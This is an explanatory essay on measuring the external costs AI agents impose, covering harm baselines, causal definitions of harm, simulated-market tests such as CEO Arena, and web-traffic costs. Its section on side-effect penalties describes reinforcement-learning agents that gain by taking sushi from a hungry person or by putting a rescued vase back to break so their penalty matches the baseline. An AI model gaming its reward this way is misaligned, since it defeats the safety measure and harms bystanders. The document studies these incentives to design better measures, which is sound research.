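Comparing an action with doing nothing from that step on isolates the cost of that action. If the agent has sent 49 requests and is about to send another, this baseline compares sending it with stopping, and the cost is 1.2 cents. Over the whole search, these costs add up to 60 cents. The baseline works less well when the agent could still repair earlier harm. If it has already placed a hold on a room, doing nothing leaves the hold in place, so keeping it appears to impose no cost on anyone.

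The choice of baseline doesn't have to affect what the agent does. Going from 50 requests to 100 adds 60 cents to the cost measured against any of the three whole-search baselines, so a charge based on any of them gives the agent the same reason to stop at 50. But if the baseline is the 100-request agent, the charge at 50 requests is negative, and the traveller would receive 60 cents. Someone with no travel plans could collect $1.20 by switching on an agent and sending no requests.

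An authority could avoid these payments by setting every negative charge to zero. Then 50 requests and 100 requests would both be free, and the agent would send 100. A lenient baseline therefore preserves incentives only if somebody is willing to pay when the agent does better than the baseline.

### When a baseline rewards interference

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, met a related problem when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. One is the baseline state, and the other is a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives:

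*task reward − β × deviation from the baseline*

The number β sets how much side effects matter relative to the task. It should be large enough that the agent walks around a vase to avoid breaking it, but small enough that the agent will break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

An earlier measure of deviation asked only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. After any irreversible change the penalty was already at its maximum, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare another hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which counts the options lost:

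*deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)*

N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state s. R measures how easily the agent can reach s from the baseline state or from the current one. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can eventually reach s and 0 if it can't. If there are four states, all reachable from the baseline, and breaking a vase makes two of them unreachable, the deviation is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

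The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, but using it can penalize the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which is unrelated to the sushi. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the person eats it.

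In the tests, an agent scored 1 for reaching the goal without interfering and 0 for taking the sushi. Averaged over 20 runs, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability and the starting state as the baseline, the score fell to 0, so the safety penalty made the agent worse. The older measure did not have this effect, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

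A booking agent could have the same incentive. If it were penalised for every room that became unavailable after it started searching, other travellers' ordinary bookings would count as damage, and the agent would do better by preventing them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this idea into a formal test. The test removes the task reward and keeps only the part of the reward that concerns side effects. If the agent could then score higher by departing from the baseline course of action, it has an incentive to interfere.

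The problem in the sushi case disappears if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, because the person eats the sushi in both the baseline and the actual outcome. But this baseline created a new problem in another of the 2018 tests, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because a broken vase matched the baseline.

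Comparing with inaction from each step on prevents this, since putting the vase back then counts as a new harm. To catch delayed effects, the designer must also project both situations forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either. But the 2020 paper describes a case where this fails. An agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whatever it does next. From then on, the vase breaks in the inaction baseline too, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The forgotten hold on a hotel room has the same structure.

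Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing with inaction from the start. The 2018 results suggest that penalising only permanent losses of options would allow this without making the agent put the vase back on the belt. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent incurs no penalty and has nothing to undo. But this would miss most of the external cost in the booking example. The delay ends when the requests stop, and every state can still be reached, so the agent would incur no penalty for taking 90 cents' worth of other people's time.

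Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no extra penalty when compared with a crash. The 2020 paper leaves open the choice of a better baseline.

### Harm to particular people

All of these comparisons can hide harm if they use averages. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, so comparing survival rates does not reveal the deaths that Treatment 2 causes.

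| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died, but survive | 30% | 40% |
| Would have survived, but die | 0% | 10% |
| Net gain in survival | 30 points | 30 points |

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, here no treatment. They count only the cases where the person would have been better off under the default:

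*harm = the expected value of max(0, wellbeing under the default action − actual wellbeing)*

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Benefit is defined the same way but counts gains instead of losses, and benefit minus harm always equals the net change in average wellbeing.

An agent's effects on a shared system can cancel out in the same way. Suppose an agent's activity saves half of a site's users 5 cents of time each and costs the other half 5 cents each. The net external cost is zero, which is the right figure for a Pigouvian charge but can't be used to decide whom to compensate. Before subtracting the gains, the average loss across all users is 2.5 cents.

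Ordinary data are not enough to measure harm under this definition. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so survival rates alone do not show how many patients a treatment killed who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues therefore need a causal model, a set of equations that describe how actions lead to outcomes. Without a full model, an analyst may be able to calculate only an upper limit on the harm.

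### When somebody else would have done it anyway

Even a comparison for one particular person can fail. Suppose an agent puts a hold on the last available hotel room in town and forgets about it. The room stays empty, and a would-be guest loses the $10 benefit of staying there. If the agent had not placed the hold, a second agent would have placed and forgotten the same hold a moment later. The guest loses $10 with or without the first agent, so a simple comparison gives an external cost of zero.

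Philosophers call this pre-emption. Richens and colleagues discuss a version in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They separate Alice's direct effect on Bob from the effect she has by making Eve's theft unnecessary. To find the direct effect in the hotel case, we imagine that the first agent places no hold and the second agent still does nothing, as actually happened. The guest then gets the room, so the first agent's direct harm is $10.

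Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reach the same answer by another route. Their definition has two main conditions:

- The person ends up below a default level of wellbeing.
- The action, in place of some alternative, caused this outcome in place of a better one.

Their test for causation lets an analyst change the action while keeping some facts as they actually were. Here the analyst keeps the fact that the second agent placed no hold. Without the first agent's hold, the guest would then have had the room, so that hold caused the loss. If the default is that the guest gets the room, both conditions are met and the first agent harmed the guest.

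The right answer depends on how it will be used. Restraining only the first agent would not have helped the guest, so zero is correct for someone deciding whether to restrain that agent alone. Zero is a poor basis for liability, because the second agent placed no hold and is assigned no cost either. Measuring the agents one at a time would attribute none of the $10 to either agent, although removing both would have saved the guest the whole amount.

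### The default is also a choice

The two definitions differ mainly in the default. Richens and colleagues use a default action, while Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing and consider every available alternative. Beckers and colleagues therefore conclude that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, instead of 0 and 10 per cent. Treatment 1 leaves 20 per cent of patients to die, and Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, or 16 per cent of all patients. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent, and all of them count as harmed, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

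Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the usual drug to a patient, who then has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If prescribing that drug is the default, the drug is compared with itself, and the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the sensible default in such a case is no treatment. The objection still applies to any baseline based on normal practice. Under such a baseline, a booking agent that sends 100 requests has an external cost of zero if the standard agent also sends 100, even though other people lose $1.20.

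Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition classifies too many acts as harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch the river. One will shoot him if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second marksman shoots the soldier. A rescue attempt could not have saved him. But an analyst who holds fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire can describe a successful rescue and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier. Holding facts fixed solves the hotel case, but here it means comparing the officer's choice with a rescue that could not have happened.

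The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer says the only other option was a worse crash. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. The injury is the same in both accounts, but only Bob's includes an alternative that would have left him unhurt. Similarly, an operator who compares 50 requests only with 100 leaves out the option of requesting all the site's listings at once.

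A default level of wellbeing also helps distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, Robin would have been better off with the gift, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues explain this by setting Robin's default at his wellbeing without the clubs. They treat tipping the same way. A waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

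These defaults depend on what people are entitled to expect, so they are better suited to judging blame than to measuring an external cost. If users of the reservation site have no claim to a fast page, a slow page is already part of their default, and the delay the agent causes does not count as harm under this definition. The users still lose 90 cents' worth of time at 100 requests, and the decision about how many requests are worth sending has to take that loss into account.

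## Measuring the effect on others by swapping one agent in a simulated market

In a real market, nobody can observe the same week of trading both with and without an agent. In a simulation, a tester can run the week twice, once with the agent and once with a chosen baseline in its place, and subtract one result from the other. This procedure is called matched replacement. Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) applied it in *CEO Arena* to AI agents that run competing companies.

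### One market, run twice

CEO Arena simulates 500 days in a market of eight companies. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash and the same inventory, and sells three products to three kinds of customer. Every seven days, each company's agent studies the company's records and public market information, then sets prices, inventory levels and budgets for areas such as advertising and product development. It can't message its rivals or see their accounts. Customers choose among all the companies' products or buy nothing, so a company that makes a sale often takes it from a rival.

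A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its leftover stock, minus what the company was worth at the start.

In the reference market, eight different language models run the companies. To measure the effect of one model, B, the researchers ran the market again with a simple program called Rule in place of B. Rule keeps the starting prices, restocks to fixed levels and spends $175 a day on development, marketing and service, whatever its rivals do. The other seven models still run their companies, and the random seed (a number that fixes chance events, such as swings in demand) stays the same. Those seven models make all their decisions again, so they can adapt to Rule as they adapted to B.

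The researchers then calculated three differences:

*private difference = B's score − Rule's score in B's seat*

*directed effect on rival A = A's score with B − A's score with Rule in B's seat*

*market difference = total score of all eight companies with B − total score of all eight with Rule*

Each total consists of the score in B's seat and the scores of the seven rivals. Subtracting seat by seat therefore gives:

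*market difference = private difference + the sum of the seven directed effects*

A negative directed effect means that the rival did worse alongside B than alongside Rule.

Eight models and Rule compete for eight seats, so there are nine possible lineups, each leaving out one candidate. The researchers ran every lineup with three seeds, for 27 main runs, and added 26 runs to test robustness. Eighteen of these ran each lineup twice more with one of the three seeds, number 11. In the other eight, a program called No Action took each model's seat in turn and left the company's starting settings unchanged.

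### Similar profits, opposite effects

| Difference from Rule, average of three seeds (thousands of US dollars) | Private difference | Total effect on rivals | Market difference | Seeds with a positive market difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.36 | 350.33 | 466.68 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 131.55 | −221.22 | −89.66 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23.28 | 133.64 | 156.92 | 2 of 3 |
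| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.62 | −97.82 | −84.20 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −53.09 | 108.87 | 55.78 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54.96 | −518.29 | −573.25 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −327.00 | −131.05 | −458.05 | 0 of 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −460.22 | −179.67 | −639.88 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from OpenAI, were the two most profitable agents. Sol's private difference was about $15,000 higher than Astra's. But compared with Rule, the eight companies together did $89,660 worse with Sol and $466,680 better with Astra. Choosing by private profit would therefore favor Sol, even though the companies' combined result was more than half a million dollars lower with Sol than with Astra.

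The eight companies lost money overall in all three reference markets with either Astra or Rule, but they lost less with Astra.

Astra's rivals had $436,890 less combined revenue than with Rule but spent $792,840 less, so Astra did not help them by leaving them more customers. Sol's rivals lost $1,066,090 in revenue and cut spending by only $882,240. Changes in the value of leftover stock account for the rest of the difference in rivals' scores. Two-thirds of all companies in the main runs ended with a negative score, so a company that sold less could still score higher if it also stopped overspending. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, spent between $150,000 and $320,000 less on innovation with Astra in the market, depending on the seed. Yan and colleagues do not claim that Astra caused this drop in spending.

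### How much of the effect is noise

When No Action replaced Rule as the baseline, the market difference kept its sign for seven of the eight agents, all but Qwen. The total effect on rivals kept its sign for only five. At seed 11, rivals earned $170,340 more alongside Astra than alongside Rule, but $152,470 less than alongside No Action. Both comparisons use the same Astra results, so rivals earned about $323,000 more alongside No Action than alongside Rule. No Action spends nothing on advertising or development and is a weak competitor, which may explain the difference. Sol's effect on rivals was negative against both baselines.

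Repeating the runs shows how much the results vary when nothing in the design changes. Adding up the directed effects that the researchers report for each run gives these totals:

| Total effect on the seven rivals, compared with Rule (thousands of US dollars) | Astra | Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seed 11, main run | 365.87 | −332.57 |
| Seed 11, first repeat | −167.57 | −346.98 |
| Seed 11, second repeat | 312.72 | −319.71 |
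| Seed 29 | 518.56 | 196.75 |
| Seed 47 | 166.55 | −527.84 |

Astra's effect changed sign between runs with the same seed, and Sol's changed sign between seeds. The difference between the two agents is more reliable than either agent's own figure, because Astra's total was higher than Sol's in all five comparisons, by $179,000 to $698,000.

Runs with the same seed differ because the seed controls only the simulator, not the randomness in the language models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, and they still varied at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. In a market, one different price in the first week can change every later decision by all eight companies.

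The effects of one particular agent on another are the least certain. The researchers highlighted pairs whose average effect over the five comparisons was larger than its standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary. Only four of the 56 pairs met this threshold: Astra's positive effects on the two DeepSeek models, Sol's negative effect on Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's negative effect on Doubao.

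Yan and colleagues say that this is not a significance test, and it is an easy standard to meet. If no agent had any real effect on another, and the five comparisons were independent and normally distributed, each pair would still pass about 9 per cent of the time. About five of the 56 pairs would then pass by chance, so chance alone could explain the four that did. The data may support a claim about Sol's effect on its rivals as a group, but they are too thin to justify charging Sol for its effect on Sonnet in particular.

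### Rivals, customers and suppliers

Even if the effect on rivals were perfectly stable, not all of it would be an external cost. When a customer buys from Sol instead of Sonnet, Sonnet's lost profit is a pecuniary externality. Sol's private gain of $131,550 offsets more than half of the $221,220 that its rivals lost. No company gained the remaining $89,660, but customers or suppliers may have, and the score doesn't count either group.

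A tester could estimate the customers' side from CEO Arena's own model of how they choose. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) uses the same kind of model, called a logit model, for companies that ship goods by sea. Its formula for consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, is:

*consumer surplus = (D/β) × ln[exp(V₀) + Σ exp(V)]*

D is the number of customers, V is the attractiveness of each offer given its price, and V₀ is the attractiveness of buying nothing. β is how much attractiveness an offer loses for each extra dollar of price. Suppose there is one offer, V and V₀ are both zero, and β is 0.05. The surplus is 20 × ln 2, or $13.86 per customer. A $5 price cut raises V to 0.25 and the surplus to $16.52. The average customer gains $2.66, less than the full $5, because only about half of customers buy.

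According to the paper, the level of this surplus depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, but differences between two situations with the same demand do not. That suits matched replacement, which uses only differences. In CEO Arena, however, advertising raises a product's attractiveness, so the formula would count an advertising campaign as a benefit to customers even if it told them nothing useful.

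The effect on customers can't be safely inferred from the firms' profits. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets in which language models set prices for four competing firms. When OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano ran all four, prices drifted above the level a cartel would choose. The firms' combined profit was 0.255 in the simulation's units, compared with 0.326 under ordinary competition. Consumer surplus was 0.290, compared with 1.02 under competition and 0.36 under a cartel. Firms and customers both did worse than under competition, so the firms' lost profit was not a transfer to anyone in the market.

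Whether high prices destroy value depends on how the simulator models demand. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares two designs. In a market for identical products, the price only determined how firms and customers split a fixed surplus. In a logit market, where customers can decline to buy, some pricing agents destroyed 15 per cent of the total value available under competition. CEO Arena's customers can also decline to buy, so some of the losses there could be destroyed value rather than transfers to firms.

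*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain of two farms, two roasters and two retailers. Each model in turn ran one roaster while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. As the tested roaster, Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,400. But the two farms, which supply the roasters, together earned only $3,100 when they dealt with Sonnet, compared with $10,500 when they dealt with Astra.

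Sugiura and colleagues describe Sonnet's lead as largely a transfer from the farms, which it bargained down. The farms are counterparties that could refuse its offers, so hard bargaining alone does not make their loss an external cost. But all six firms together earned about $10,000 less with Sonnet than with Astra, which a pure transfer would not explain. Each figure is an average of only three runs, however.

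### What a version with bystanders would record

In CEO Arena, companies affect one another by competing for customers, advertising attention and contracts, and by reacting to one another's public prices. They don't share a server that can slow down or a supply that can run out. To measure harm to bystanders, the simulator would also need a shared system with limited capacity and people who use that system without dealing with the agent.

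Suppose a tester simulates the reservation site from the booking example and compares an agent that sends 100 requests with one that sends 50. The other users all book by hand. If the tester measured results only for people with agents, they would report the traveller's 10-cent gain from the extra requests and miss the 60 cents that those requests cost the site and its other users.

To find the missing 60 cents, the tester would have to record each agent's number of requests, the site's running costs and every user's waiting time in both runs. Some users will give up, and a log of only completed bookings will omit their losses. Users may also spend time protecting themselves, for instance by checking repeatedly that a booking still exists. If the tester stores waiting times in seconds and converts them into money afterwards, someone who puts a different value on an hour can redo the sum.

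*HarvestBench* (2026) shows that a test can include a victim who takes no part in the transactions. It measures whether agents avoid killing animals when their task does not mention the harm and avoiding it uses extra fuel. The result shows how much fuel an agent will give up to spare a bystander, not how much the bystander loses.

### An earlier measure from Melting Pot

The idea of scoring the other agents in a simulation is older than language-model agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of small game worlds for agents that learn from rewards. Testers place the agents they are evaluating (the focal population) among players they have already trained (the background population). The main score is the focal agents' average reward.

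Leibo and colleagues also proposed a secondary measure, the average reward of the background players. If it falls when the focal agents join, those agents may be imposing what the paper calls negative externalities. In Commons Harvest, one of the simulated worlds, players pick apples that stop growing back once a patch is bare. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch destroys everyone's future harvest there. That is a real loss, and much closer to an external cost than a lost sale in CEO Arena.

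The paper also suggested measuring inequality among the background players, to see whether they shared any benefit or harm fairly. CEO Arena goes further: it reports the effect on each rival separately and specifies what replaces the agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which expanded the collection to more than 50 worlds, kept the background players' reward as a secondary measure.

Melting Pot also includes a test, absent from matched replacement, in which every player is a copy of the same agent. Swapping one agent shows only how one more such agent affects a given market. If a website slows slightly until it nears capacity and then slows sharply, a swap on a quiet site will understate the harm that occurs when everyone uses the same agent.

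### Choices for the tester

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for coding agents in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36. Runs with new seeds test whether an effect holds in different market conditions, while repeated runs with the same seed measure how much the agents vary on their own.

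In CEO Arena, the typical standard deviation of a directed effect is about $114,000. Detecting an effect of $50,000 on one rival would take roughly 40 matched pairs of runs, given the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Yan and colleagues had five for each pair of agents. More runs would take a lot of computation, since the 53 they completed used at least 8.25 billion tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

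Careful use of random numbers can remove some of the noise, though not the randomness in the language models. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that sharing a seed is not enough, because once one run draws a random number that the other doesn't, every later draw can differ. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) recommends tying each draw to a particular event, so that the same customer gets the same draws in both runs. CEO Arena partly does this by giving each seat, and the market as a whole, a separate stream of random numbers.

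The reference policy should resemble whatever would really run in the agent's place, and Astra's change of sign is a good reason to report results for at least two reference policies. A policy can also be poorly suited to the test market. The researchers chose Rule's settings in trials with nine companies, then used it in markets of eight with the same pool of customers, so each company had 12.5 per cent more potential customers.

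The tester must also choose whether the other agents may adapt. If they can, the measured effect includes their reactions, sensible or not. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 spent more on development and innovation with Sol in the market than with Rule at all three seeds, and that spending counts towards Sol's measured effect on Claude Sonnet 5. A tester could instead replay the other agents' recorded decisions and change only the agent being swapped. This would isolate the direct effect and remove much of the noise, but it would miss any reaction that the agent predictably provokes. Deciding whether to admit an agent to a market requires the figure with adaptation. Anyone setting a charge should look at both figures, because the difference between them is the part of the effect that depends on other agents' decisions.

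The log should record revenue, spending and leftover stock separately for each company, because a reader who saw only the total would have thought that Astra brought its rivals more business. It should also record when an agent fails to act. Sonnet 5 did not submit a valid decision in 407 of its 1,680 weekly turns in the main runs, and in those weeks its company kept its old settings. Some of the apparent effect of Sonnet's strategy therefore comes from its company running without new decisions about a quarter of the time.

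## Measuring costs on live websites, markets and inboxes

Nobody can run last Tuesday on a live website again without the agents. The site's owner can still estimate what they cost other people by measuring the parts separately and adding them up:

*external cost = cost to the site + delay and lost places + defensive spending − benefits to others*

Defensive spending is what people spend to protect themselves from agents. The same types of cost can be added up for a stock exchange or an inbox, though their sizes differ and some are much harder to measure than others.

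### Finding the agents in the traffic

Server logs record requests but not on whose behalf they were made, and many bots don't identify themselves. Weinberg (2025) found in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* that the visitor analytics tools used by online collections count bots poorly. Most collections noticed the bots only when they began to disrupt the site, so there may be no reliable baseline for a before-and-after comparison.

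Even a perfect count of bots would be too broad for measuring what agents cost a website, because it would include training crawlers, which copy pages in bulk to build AI models. Those crawlers also cost the site money, but a measure of agent costs should include only the requests that agents make to carry out tasks for their principals.

Sorting visitors into humans and bots doesn't show which of them do harm, either. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, notes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans". A browser that summarises the news for its owner is partly automated, for example, and so is a screen reader for someone who can't see the page.

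Misclassifying an agent's activity can harm the person using the agent. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) describes what happened when Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct. More than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay mistook this for a break-in, removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account.

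If a site knows how often its detector errs, it can correct the count. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100,000 come from agents. Its detector catches 80 per cent of agent requests but also flags 5 per cent of human ones. It flags 80,000 agent requests and 45,000 human ones, or 125,000 in total, and more than a third of those are people. The correction is:

*agent requests = (flagged − false-alarm rate × all requests) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

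Here that gives (125,000 − 50,000) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 100,000. The site's operator can estimate the detection rate by sending in test agents, and the false-alarm rate from a sample of visitors known to be people. The operator needs to recheck both rates whenever agents' behavior changes.

### What the traffic figures count

Most of the widely quoted figures come from Cloudflare. *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated traffic makes up more than half of what reaches the sites on Cloudflare's network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. At an August 2026 press briefing, covered in DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*, the company said that bots made about 60 per cent of requests for web pages and that agent traffic had grown by about 1,700 per cent in a year.

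*Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, uses "agent traffic" loosely for everything non-human, including search engines and training crawlers, so none of this means that agents make up half of the traffic. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52 per cent of requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Another 36 per cent or so came from crawlers that mix training with search or agent use, and a site can't tell which of these purposes a given request serves.

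A second security company, HUMAN Security, found even faster growth, according to Fortune (2026). Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose by 7,851 per cent in a year, to nearly 80 times its earlier level. But training crawlers still made up 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic, so agents accounted for less than a third. The two companies see different websites and may define an agent differently, which could explain why one growth rate is more than four times the other. Growth rates also don't measure the amount of agent traffic, which could still be small if it started from a very low level.

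Cloudflare's figure is a share of page requests. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out that it excludes video streaming, mobile apps, gaming and email, and doesn't measure bandwidth. Streaming one film can use as much bandwidth as loading thousands of pages.

Cloudflare also sells site owners tools to see which bots visit, block them and charge them for access, so it gains when the problem looks large. Weiss and colleagues drew their data partly from a presentation to Cloudflare's investors. The figures may well be right, but they are shares of traffic. To work out the cost, a site owner has to find out what resources the requests use.

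### The cost of one more request

Bots can cost a website more per pageview than people do. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reports in a set of slides on bot traffic that bots make 35 per cent of its pageviews but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Per pageview, a bot generates about three and a half times as much of this expensive traffic as a person does. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in caches, which are servers near readers. If a cache has no copy of a page, the request goes on to the main data centre, which costs more. People tend to read the same pages as each other, so a cache can often answer their requests, but crawlers also visit pages that hardly anyone opens.

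An owner who divided the whole bill by the number of requests would miss this difference, because that gives the average cost, and a charge should reflect the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more request. Suppose the site with a million daily requests spends $10,000 a day on servers, staff and everything else. The average cost is 1 cent a request. If the 100,000 agent requests disappeared, the site would still pay its staff and most of its other bills, and would save perhaps $300. The marginal cost is therefore 0.3 cents a request, as in the booking example, and an owner who charged the average would charge more than three times that amount.

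The average cost per request can also understate the cost of extra requests. When a site's servers are close to their limit, more traffic may force it to buy more servers. The cost depends on which page is requested and when. On 8 May 2025, when Leo XIV became pope, many readers opened the same Wikipedia article while editors kept changing it. Each edit made the stored copies out of date, so even ordinary readers' requests reached the data centre. A thousand requests from agents would have cost Wikimedia more that evening than on a quiet night.

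A site owner can estimate the marginal cost of agent traffic by limiting agents' access during randomly chosen hours and comparing server use with the other hours. This captures costs that vary from hour to hour, but not the cost of servers the owner will have to buy next year if agent traffic keeps growing. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity* that websites don't charge visitors per request partly because a single request costs so little. They expect traffic to surge as agents browse on people's behalf, with site owners paying for it.

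Actual bills are rare, but Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported one in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024). A single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May of that year and cost the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges, or about 7 cents a gigabyte. This is close to a true marginal cost, because the site would not have paid it without the crawler. The crawler was collecting files in bulk rather than carrying out tasks for users, so the cost per gigabyte applies to agents better than the total does.

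Wikimedia used 50 per cent more bandwidth for downloads of images and other media than in January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models, its staff wrote in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*. To turn that percentage into money, we would need to know what Wikimedia pays for each extra gigabyte.

### Other people's time

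The site's own costs are easier to measure than the costs to its other users. In the booking example, delay to other users makes up three-quarters of the external cost but does not appear on any invoice.

Analysts usually price delay by multiplying the time lost by what an hour is worth to the people who lose it. They often base that hourly value on wages, or on what people pay to avoid waiting, such as a toll on a faster road. At $18 an hour, a second is worth half a cent, so the 0.9 cents of delay that each request causes in the booking example represents 1.8 seconds of waiting in total across everyone on the site.

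A standard queueing model explains how one short request can waste so much time. Requests arrive at random and a server handles them one by one. If it can handle C requests a second on average and receives T, the average response time is 1/(C − T) seconds. If people make H of those requests, their combined waiting grows with each extra agent request by:

*extra waiting for people = H ÷ (C − T)²*

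Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second and people send 80.

| Agent requests per second (invented figures) | Average response time | Extra waiting for people from one more agent request | Value at $18 an hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.05 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.1 cents |
| 10 | 0.10 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 cents |
| 15 | 0.20 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.6 cents |

At 15 agent requests a second, one more request adds 3.2 seconds to visitors' combined waiting time, because the server has almost no spare capacity and the request slows everybody down a little. The page still responds in a fifth of a second, and few visitors would complain. The 1.8 seconds in the booking example corresponds to about 13 agent requests a second.

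The table also shows why a charge and a damages claim should use different numbers. Ten agent requests a second double the response time for people from 0.05 to 0.10 seconds. With 80 human requests a second, this adds 4 seconds of waiting for every second the server runs, an average of 0.4 seconds per agent request. The marginal delay at that point is 0.8 seconds per agent request. A charge should use 0.8, because it has to influence whether somebody sends the next request. A damages claim for the whole loss should use 0.4, because multiplying the marginal delay by the number of agent requests would give twice the actual loss.

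The model counts only the time people spend waiting, because a delayed agent usually doesn't hold up a person. It also treats 3,600 people who each lose a second as equal to one person who loses an hour, though hardly anyone can use a single second. But someone who gives up on the page loses more than the seconds spent waiting. It is therefore safer to publish the seconds lost and the number of people who left alongside the dollar amount.

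### A lost place in a queue

When an agent takes someone's place, the loss depends on how it got there. Suppose 30 people are waiting to speak to a hotel's booking desk and each call takes two minutes. If an agent jumps to the front, all 30 wait two minutes longer, an hour in total, worth $18. But its principal waits an hour less than they would have at the back, so the total waiting time hasn't changed. The jump is a transfer from the people in the queue to the principal, and most people would call it unfair.

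The answer is different if the call would never have happened without the agent. When an agent calls only to check a price that its principal will probably ignore, and gets in ahead of the same 30 people, they lose an hour without saving anyone else an hour.

When places are limited, as with restaurant tables or concert tickets, we can value a displaced person's loss as the most they would have paid minus the price. Someone who would have paid $60 for a $40 ticket loses $20. If the agent's principal attends, we have to weigh that person's enjoyment against the loss. If the seat stays empty, the only offset is the ticket price, which the seller has kept. Measuring displacement therefore requires records of who tried to book and failed, and of whether people used what their agents booked.

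### Before and after, with a group for comparison

A site owner who blocks agents can compare its traffic before and after the block. When Read the Docs did this, daily downloads fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200. A drop that large and sudden leaves little doubt about the cause. Smaller changes are harder to attribute to the block, because traffic also rises and falls with holidays, news and repairs.

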